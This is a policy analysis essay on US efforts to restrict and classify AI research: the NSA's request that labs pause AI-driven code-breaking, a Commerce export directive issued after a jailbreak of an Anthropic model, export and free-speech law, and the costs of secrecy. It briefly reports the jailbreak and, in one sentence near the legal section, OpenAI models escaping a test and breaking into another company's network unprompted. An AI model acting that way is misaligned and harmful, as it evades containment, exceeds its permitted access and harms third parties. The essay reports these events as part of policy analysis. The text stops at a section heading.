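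That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began reporting unexpectedly fast progress to the NSA and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government. VandeHei reports that the labs had not broken the encryption in general use but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA then asked the labs to stop. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters, and Google's nearly stopped in November. The pause may not have been total. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency.

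The public learned of this gradually. On November 30, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption standards. Outside cryptographers found it interesting but no threat to anything in use. By then, rumors had been circulating for days that somebody had broken something more important. Also on November 30, The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work that might lead to breakthroughs in cryptography.

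On December 2 the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Operators were to list where they used vulnerable encryption, assess the risks and start replacing it. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA added that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, called such a warning "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, endorsed the government's call.

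A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), which sets civilian encryption standards, said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organizations should aggressively speed up the move to them. It did not name any affected algorithm.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed part of the story on December 5. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography in use. They said these weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They planned to replace the encryption in their own systems by mid-2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. They did not mention any pause.

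### The rules the NSA was considering

On December 6, Reuters reported the NSA's proposals for clearances and a first look at findings. Geo News also ran the story, as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency had already shown its proposals to the companies. It was also considering ways to limit how well commercial customers could use AI to find weaknesses in codes.

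Giving the NSA a first look at results resembles the voluntary review of 1981, but that review covered papers that researchers wanted to publish and left the final decision to them. Under the first look, a company might have to show the NSA a result that it had no plans to publish, perhaps before most of its own staff had heard of it. The clearances would go further than anything Inman obtained, because they would determine who could do the research.

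AI companies have already begun to limit customers voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could also block a cryptographer testing a code to improve it, since the request may look much the same. They also cannot stop anyone from using a downloadable Chinese model, which may reach the same ability a few months later.

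OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a December 6 podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how companies do such research and who sees the results. He called encryption something of a "special case" because of the government's strong interest in it, so his remarks do not endorse government control over AI research in general. VandeHei also considers the government's approach smart and proactive.

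There are good reasons for at least some temporary secrecy. Intelligence officials fear Chinese theft, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Replacing the encryption will not protect messages they have already copied, and some hardware is difficult or impossible to update. If the labs published a working attack now, they would help spies and criminals long before most organizations could defend themselves.

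Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, also argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Security researchers routinely wait to publish a flaw until the people responsible have had time to fix it. This supports withholding the details for a while, but it does not show that the labs should stop looking for flaws.

### The objections to stopping the research

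The fear of theft supports a pause only if the labs cannot protect what they find. Otherwise, the labs could continue the research under tighter security, and defenders would learn sooner which codes to replace. A spy could also still steal existing findings during a pause.

Many cryptographers object to a pause because they learn which codes are safe by trying to break them. "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers," Blaze (2026) wrote on November 30. Matt Blaze, who found the flaw in the Clipper Chip, defended Anthropic's research although he thinks there is much to criticize about the company. Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that limits on researchers could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed to attack.

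Anthropic and OpenAI do not seem to agree fully with the NSA either. Their joint statement cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is compatible with Altman's remarks, which addressed only who should decide. By December 7 the opposition included "industry heavyweights and independent experts", according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

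The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the NSA's effort was doomed because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

Outside researchers sometimes rediscover a secret cryptographic method within a few years, but a company can sometimes keep one secret for much longer at the NSA's request. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography and kept them secret. The RSA paper followed about four years after their version of the same method. IBM researchers discovered a powerful code-breaking technique while designing an encryption standard in the 1970s. They made the standard resistant to it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the technique secret. Academics did not publish it until 1990, about 16 years later.

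In the 1970s, however, very few people outside intelligence agencies were looking for such techniques. In 2026 two companies using general-purpose models separately found weaknesses within a few months. They have not said whether they found the same ones. But if their models were good enough to find weaknesses, models from other companies, including Chinese ones, probably will be before long.

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Those figures imply that the pause used up almost two-thirds of the American lead, but this is probably too pessimistic. The 90-day figure measures general ability, and Anthropic's models kept improving during the pause, so its researchers may make up some of the lost time when they start again. Chinese labs may also not be working on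 the problem, though it would be unwise to count on that after the NSA's public warning.

The warning shows how hard it is to keep this sort of secret. Organizations had to know that something was wrong before they would spend money on new encryption, but the government's press release also revealed to every rival that AI could find such weaknesses. Rivals did not need to look for indirect clues, as Flyorov did when he noticed missing names in physics journals. Outside experts immediately began to guess from the NSA's guidance which codes were involved.

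Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the public learned enough to panic but too little to plan. He fears that a rushed replacement of encryption will be expensive and break important systems. As he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they speak out, they could lose access to information about the most important event in their field during their careers.

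A second source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could be forbidden from looking at their own work if it were classified. Davida was not allowed to discuss his cipher in 1978, but nobody tried to stop him from reading his own notes. The companies would have to seek exemptions for the foreign researchers or limit the research to American staff.

Many researchers also distrust the NSA, which would see the findings first. The agency might want to fix a weakness, or to keep it secret and use it for spying. Castro recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a standard for generating cryptographic keys, which NIST later withdrew. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the labs found, a question nobody can answer without access to classified information. A rule giving the NSA the first look would be easier to defend if another body, with no interest in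 breaking codes, saw the findings at the same time.

### How codes differ from training methods

The controls on cryptography cover what an AI system discovers, while the wider proposals cover how a lab builds the system. A weakness in a code also becomes much less dangerous once people have replaced the code, so the labs and the government can keep the details secret for a limited time while they work to get it replaced. Training methods have no comparable fix. If a Chinese lab learns how to train models more cheaply, the United States cannot make that knowledge useless by updating its own computers.

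Secrecy about training methods could therefore drag on, because officials would have no obvious moment to end it. But it would do less direct harm to the public than secrecy about cryptography. People are at risk if nobody tells them that their encryption is weak, but they are usually no worse off for not knowing how a lab made its training cheaper.

The three companies could also agree to a pause relatively easily. Few of their customers pay them to break codes, so they gave up little income, and the NSA probably knows more about the subject than any other agency. If the government asked the companies to stop improving their training methods, they would give up work their next products depend on. Their cooperation in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that they would accept the wider proposals.

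Secrets about cryptographic weaknesses are hard to separate completely from secrets about how to train AI models. The labs found the weaknesses with models that are good at mathematics in general, and a rival that stole the methods for training such a model could look for weaknesses itself. Clearances for cryptographers would not prevent that. Someone who mainly wants to keep code-breaking abilities from China could reasonably conclude that the government should protect the training methods as well.

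A rule that classified any training method that might help break encryption would be hard to limit, because it would give the government a reason to classify much of what AI labs do.

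## Whether United States law would permit classifying AI research

No court has decided whether the US government can make a private lab keep its own training methods secret. Several existing powers cover some of what a lab knows, but none clearly lets an official classify a method that a company developed with its own money. Congress could pass a law that clearly allowed this, though courts might refuse to enforce it against researchers who wanted to publish.

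### What the existing secrecy powers reach

The classification order that Obama signed in 2009 covers only the government's own information and information under its control. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. A lab's method did not originate with an agency, so the NSA probably could not classify it just because the lab showed it to officials and left them a copy.

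The government can, however, classify what its own staff write about a lab's work. If the NSA tests a model and finds that it can break a code, the government owns the test report even though it does not own the model. Lab employees who receive the report under a clearance may not discuss it freely, although the lab could still publish what its own researchers found independently. It could be hard to prove who learned what from whom. People who hold classified information can challenge its classification internally, and a panel of experts and senior officials rules on appeals. ISOO issued new procedures for those appeals in August 2026.

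A contract gives the government much more control. An agency that hires a company for classified work specifies what the company must protect. The company needs a facility clearance, an official decision that it can handle classified material. Its senior managers and the employees who see the material need personal clearances. The company must also show that foreign owners cannot influence the classified work, which could be awkward for a lab with large foreign investors. But the contract covers only the work it describes. A lab could put a classified project in a separate unit, as many defense contractors do, and leave its commercial research outside the contract.

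A cleared AI researcher who signed an agreement to submit writing for government review would also probably have a weak position in court if they broke it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had signed such an agreement but published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

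It is less clear whether the government could demand such an agreement from people who only want to continue privately funded research. Snepp learned his secrets from the CIA, whereas AI researchers usually develop theirs before any official knows them. The NSA's reported plan to require clearances for cryptography research would raise this question.

The Invention Secrecy Act, the law behind the secrecy orders of the 1970s, still applies only to inventors who seek patents. They cannot avoid it by applying abroad first, because doing so for an invention made in the United States requires a license.

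### Export controls and published research

Of the existing powers, export controls come closest to covering a private lab's methods. The Export Administration Regulations cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They treat an oral explanation as a release of technology, so an engineer in San Francisco might need a license to explain a controlled training method to a foreign colleague.

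The same engineer could explain the method to any American, or to a Chinese citizen with a green card, because permanent residents do not count as foreign under the rules. The rules can therefore restrict who works on a method, but they do not make it secret.

The regulations also exempt technology that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution. A separate exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. This exemption would normally cover a university group that plans to publish a new training method, but not a frontier lab that keeps the same method secret. The lab could generally escape the controls by publishing the method. Export controls might therefore stop it from selling the method privately to a Chinese company but not from posting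 it online.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the Commerce Department's exemption for published material with a similar protection for "informational materials" in sanctions law, and describes both as broadly reflecting First Amendment values. Commerce could try to narrow its exemption, but it would then face the constitutional problem that the exemption avoids.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

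The Commerce Department used these controls in a new way on June 12, 2026, when Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that led it to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular activity, takes effect at once, and normally stays private. Commerce has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

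The dispute began after a company, reportedly Amazon, showed the government a jailbreak for Fable, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal theory plausible on its face but the facts murky.

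The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about those services, but it found no precedent for using such a concern to restrict all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

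It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives an answer but not the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce issued advisory opinions stating that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

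Commerce could answer that users can distill a model, so access gives them part of the technology. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make a chat with a model a controlled release.

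Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that a model's answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled cyberweapon. This avoids the question of whether the user has received the model itself. However, the letter named the two models and did not identify any dangerous category of answers.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models four days later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the directive and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

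Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued that no law the department could plausibly cite authorized the directive, according to War on the Rocks. Because the department withdrew the controls a week later, a court may never decide whether they were legal. In August, five senators wrote to the administration to ask which powers it intended to use in future and how a company could contest a restriction (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

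The directive controlled access to finished models. It did not classify Anthropic's training methods or bar the company from publishing them. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable had never known how Anthropic trained it, and someone could learn the method without using the model.

Yet the legal argument might be stronger for methods than for access. The weakest part of the government's case was the claim that an answer from a model releases the technology behind it, whereas an engineer who teaches a foreign colleague a training recipe clearly does release information. If Commerce can treat a model as a controlled item, it could argue that the recipe is information needed to develop that item, and so is also controlled. The department has not publicly made this argument. Even if the argument succeeded, published research would still be exempt.

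### Executive Order 14409 and its classified threshold

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed a milder order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on these measures does not authorize any mandatory licensing of AI models.

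This arrangement also concerns access, in this case by the government. The order does not require labs to reveal their training methods. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, which could lead them to disclose some algorithmic secrets. The order calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but by its own terms it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a careful lab would want a signed agreement before answering.

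*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covered a lawsuit against federal agencies over the secrecy in early September. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

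The government can classify the threshold because its own officials wrote it. Enforcing a secret threshold against a private company would be much harder, because constitutional due process generally requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. That problem does not arise while the framework is voluntary, but it would if Congress made the framework compulsory or used a similar secret test to decide which research methods were classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long published thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. A law on AI research could do the same, although a training method is harder to reduce to a number.

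A company may also join a voluntary scheme because it fears what the government will do otherwise. In February and March 2026 the administration labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to Fortune (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record justifying its actions "slim". Fortune expected the government to contest the ruling. The case suggests that at least some judges will examine the evidence behind a national security claim, although it did not concern secrecy. A lab that thought officials had classified its research in retaliation could make a similar argument.

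### When nuclear law already covers an AI model

The government may already have the power to restrict what an AI model tells people about one subject, nuclear weapon design. The Atomic Energy Act classes information on that subject as "Restricted Data," which is secret no matter who produces it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton analysis by Zhang and Henderson, argues that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone "about to" break the law, and the Energy Department could demand information from the developer.

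The law might treat open and closed models differently if they can produce secret nuclear information. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the forbidden answers would be secret. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters. If people could retrieve the nuclear information from the weights, some or all of the weights might be secret as soon as training put the information in them. A developer that published them could be breaking the law without knowing that the model contained the information.

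The developer's knowledge matters because the Act's criminal provisions require either intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. In the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren appeared to infer such a reason from the danger of the article itself. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could do the same with an AI company, especially one that had publicly warned that its models might soon help people build weapons. This would in effect penalize companies for being candid about risks.

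Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" that a developer would be liable for such an output. Their estimate seems too confident, since they rely heavily on one preliminary injunction that no appeals court reviewed. A company that had tested its model and filtered its answers could reasonably say it did not expect a leak. The law is also unsettled on whether the company or the user "communicates" information that the user coaxed out of a model.

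Even on their reading, the Act would not cover the methods used to train the model. A technique that makes a model better at physics in general is not data about weapon design, even if a model trained that way might one day work out a bomb design.

### Whether a training method is protected speech

A law that classified training methods would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the algorithms used to train and run models are probably speech, while the weights probably are not. People write algorithms in languages that other people can read, and engineers discuss and refine them. Nobody discusses a model's weights number by number, and the weights serve to instruct a machine.

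Mark and Scher take this distinction mainly from *Bernstein v. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government said he needed an export license. A district court decided in 1996 that the code was speech, and a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed in 1999. Mark and Scher read the panel's opinion as excluding object code, which they compare to model weights.

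Courts do not have to follow *Bernstein*, even in California, where most of the labs are, though the opinion may still persuade judges. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's 1999 opinion later that year so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Two later decisions carry more legal weight and are less helpful to publishers. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when run. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Mark and Scher cite several other cases in which courts let the government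 restrict software, including the prosecution of an engineer for exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactors.

These cases suggest that the government might be able to stop a lab from releasing working code for a dangerous training method. They provide much less support for stopping a paper that explains the method in words. A computer cannot run a written explanation, so the government could hardly claim to be regulating only what the text does. It would be banning the idea because of what readers might learn from it. Experts can explain some of the most valuable methods in a few sentences, so a power to restrict only code would still let labs publish those methods in words.

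Mark and Scher think courts would protect academic research most strongly and might give less protection to research at a company. This could matter if a lab challenged a secrecy rule to sell its products more freely. But an employee who published a scientific paper would be doing much the same as a professor, and a court might see little reason to treat them differently.

### The test for banning publication

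According to Mark and Scher, a government ban on publishing research papers is a classic prior restraint if the papers are speech. They point out that classifying information does not by itself stop a newspaper from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when *The New York Times* began publishing them, and the government had to ask a court to intervene, and lost. They conclude that such a ban on AI research would survive only if the government could prove that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

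The Supreme Court has not adopted this test as firmly as their account implies. The phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion, which Justice Byron White joined. In its own short opinion, the Court said only that the government had a heavy burden and had not met it. White also suggested that the result might be different if Congress had expressly authorized such bans within suitable limits. A statute on AI secrecy could therefore give officials the power to act and strengthen the government's constitutional case, as the Atomic Energy Act did in the *Progressive* case.

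Still, most training methods would probably fail any test close to Stewart's. If a researcher published a way to cut training costs by a third, a Chinese lab would need time and a lot of computing power to benefit from it, and any harm to the United States would depend on what that lab did with the better model. Such damage would be very hard to call direct or immediate.

A working attack on widely used encryption would be a much stronger case, because criminals might be able to use it within days. A cheap technique that made a downloadable model good at designing biological weapons might also qualify, since its publication and any resulting deaths would be irreversible. But the government would need evidence that the technique worked, and getting that evidence might require creating the dangerous model.

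Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, which would make it hard to prove that publishing AI research is dangerous. The government now has better evidence. The senators' letter describes how OpenAI models escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's network without being told to. The incident helps show that advanced models can cause harm, but not that publishing a particular training method would.

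In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that US arms export rules violated the Constitution by requiring private researchers to get a license before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The opinion did not bind courts, but the research it concerned resembled today's AI research in being mostly mathematical and done outside government.

Congress could make publication a crime, so that the government could prosecute people afterwards instead of asking judges to ban publication in advance. Courts do not presume such punishment unconstitutional, as they do advance bans, although the First Amendment still limits it. Mark and Scher note that the government often avoids prosecuting leaks because a trial might reveal more secrets. A large company might obey the law anyway to protect its business, so the courts might never hear a challenge to it.

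Mark and Scher expect licenses for releasing models to fare better than bans on publishing research. A licensing system would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Congress could make a system for reviewing research fairer by adding the same safeguards, but officials would still be judging papers by their ideas.

A narrower law on methods might have a better chance of being upheld. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher use the case to defend controls on model releases. The Court also stressed that people remained free to speak independently of those groups. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably bar an American researcher from teaching a secret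 training method to a Chinese military laboratory, but it would have much more difficulty barring that researcher from publishing the method.

### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher find no existing law that lets an agency classify private AI research. They rely largely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used this doctrine to strike down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

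The major questions doctrine may be weaker in this field than Mark and Scher assume. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy, and the government would describe AI secrecy as a matter of national security. A 1952 case supports their conclusion better. The Court refused to let President Truman seize privately owned steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who took control of a lab's research by executive order would face much the same objection.

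The Defense Production Act is the most likely substitute for a new law. It lets the president require companies to prioritize defense orders and provide information, and President Biden relied on it in his 2023 order on AI. But Mark and Scher argue that Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict access to them. Suppressing a research paper would be a considerable stretch for a law meant to increase production.

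A new law could still work too slowly. Mark and Scher write that a major regulation may need up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and another 90 days of review. That can add up to eight months, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead, and complex rules can take more time. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from some of these steps. The law already exempts military and foreign affairs functions from public comment.

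The delay matters less for classification than for licensing. Once Congress had defined the categories of secret research, an official could classify a method in a day, without writing a new regulation. The categories would be harder to keep current. Narrow ones might soon be out of date, while broad ones would cover a lot of harmless research, and a court would be more likely to strike them down.

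### Whether the government would have to pay

A lab whose methods became secret by law might also demand compensation. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides, and the law later allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use it to evaluate competitors' products.

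The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. The law guaranteed confidentiality for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law set out how the EPA could use companies' data, and a company that still applied to sell a pesticide had accepted those terms. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could not stop the agency from using it and could only seek compensation afterwards.

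Classifying a training method would keep it from competitors, which is almost the opposite of what the EPA did. A lab that could still use the method and had never meant to publish it might lose very little. Its claim would be much stronger if the rules kept most of its staff from working with the method or stopped the lab from selling models trained with it. The claim closest to Monsanto's would arise if the government learned a method under a promise of confidentiality and gave it to a rival American lab, perhaps as part of a national project.

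Congress could try to limit such claims by warning labs in advance, as the 1978 law did, perhaps by stating that any company that trains a frontier model accepts certain conditions. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special government privilege. The government would argue that powerful AI models are more like pesticides, while the labs would argue that they are more like raisins. If the labs won, a broad classification law could become very expensive, because their methods may be worth so much.

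### China's draft export controls

China is also trying to control AI technology, mainly through export law. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The controls would not apply to foreigners who used a model through a website, app or API.

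Lutnick's directive cut off foreigners' remote access to Anthropic's models, which the Chinese draft does not restrict. The draft is closer to traditional export control because it concerns the transfer of technology, not the use of a service.

Like the American rules, the draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a lab might need permission before first releasing a restricted model. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

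China's government can also restrict the people who know the methods. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Such advice can protect knowledge that export rules for files would not cover. American officials could give similar advice, but a researcher who ignored it would have a much better chance in court than one in China.

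## Costs to open research, staff, safety work and public oversight

Even if courts upheld a secrecy law, it could do more harm than good. Nobody has measured the harm from classifying AI methods, because no government is known to have tried it on a large scale. The closest evidence comes from inventions the US government kept secret during the Second World War and from scientists who came under suspicion after 2018.

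### What wartime secrecy orders did to invention

Between 1940 and 1945 the US Patent Office put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders, about one in every 25 it received. The applications covered radar, codes and synthetic rubber, among other subjects. Inventors had no right to appeal these orders, though they can appeal secrecy orders today. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all the orders. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure the orders' effects.

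Officials picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would mislead. Gross therefore also looked at about 19,000 applications that officials had considered for secrecy and then let through, of which 13,131 became patents. This group should not show any harm caused by secrecy itself. Gross also compared long secrecy orders with short ones, since an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

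Firms that received many secrecy orders tended to leave the affected fields. Gross estimates that between the early 1930s and the late 1940s, a firm's chance of filing any patent in a field fell by about 27 percentage points more if all of its wartime applications there became secret than if hardly any did. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was 67 points. Firms that did war research under government contract had no clear loss. Patent data cannot show whether the other firms stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. Gross suspects they did less research, because small firms reacted most even though large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

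Other inventors also built less on inventions that had stayed secret for years. Gross measured this with citations, which patent examiners used to identify related earlier work. Among firms without war contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive at least one citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for year and technical field. Applications that officials had not made secret did not show this pattern. The gap came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so inventors seem to have eventually used the secret ideas, after losing several years of follow-up work.

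The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross took 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during those years and tracked their use in the text of other patents and in Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents became markedly more common in 1945, as the orders ended, and stayed so. Because this evidence comes only from published text, it cannot show whether Germany or the Soviet Union had learned of the inventions through spying.

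If AI followed the same pattern, frontier labs would probably suffer least. They resemble the war contractors, who could get permission to share a secret invention with approved partners and had the government as a customer. University groups and small developers look more like the small firms that left their fields. Delay would also do more harm in AI. Secrecy delayed patents on applications filed in 1940 by about two and a half years, and many AI methods become obsolete within that time.

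The total loss to the country may still have been modest. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war, and Gross could not establish an effect on invention as a whole.

### Scientists under suspicion

Clearances would restrict who can do the research as well as how ideas are shared. The China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 against Chinese economic espionage, is a rough guide to how scientists might respond. In practice, the department mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions in grant applications. It openly investigated about 150 of them and prosecuted about two dozen. It charged Gang Chen, a prominent engineer at MIT, and dropped the case a year later.

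*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, but 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying again, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form.

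These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. The respondents were volunteers, the survey was for an organization founded in response to Chen's case, and Xie and colleagues warn that both likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's effect. The survey also followed two years of hostility during the pandemic, and 83 percent of respondents had experienced insults outside work in the previous year.

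Actual departures also rose, but from a much lower level than the survey might suggest. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that departures of China-born scientists increased by 75 percent after the Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, according to ICAS's *Coming Home*. The Initiative was not the only cause. Xie and colleagues found that returns to China had been rising steadily for years before 2018, as Chinese universities offered more money and better laboratories.

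More recent counts are less complete. At least 85 scientists working in the United States took full-time posts in China between the start of 2024 and November 2025, more than half of them in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025). That count includes only known moves, so it cannot be compared with the yearly totals to show a fall.

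After the National Institutes of Health investigated researchers' foreign ties, American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost their funding for several years.

The record is more reassuring for AI. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. Those years included the pandemic and most of the China Initiative.

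But one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the company behind the leading open-weight model of late 2026. A policy that drove away even a few more people like Yang could harm the United States more than the theft of many files. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that a growing number of talented Chinese researchers never come to the United States, a loss that a study of people who had already arrived would miss.

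The comparison with AI secrecy is loose because none of these scientists needed a clearance and most of their research was open. A clearance system with clear rules might frighten scientists less than investigations that seemed arbitrary, but it would also exclude many of them outright, which the China Initiative never did.

### What a citizenship rule would mean for a lab

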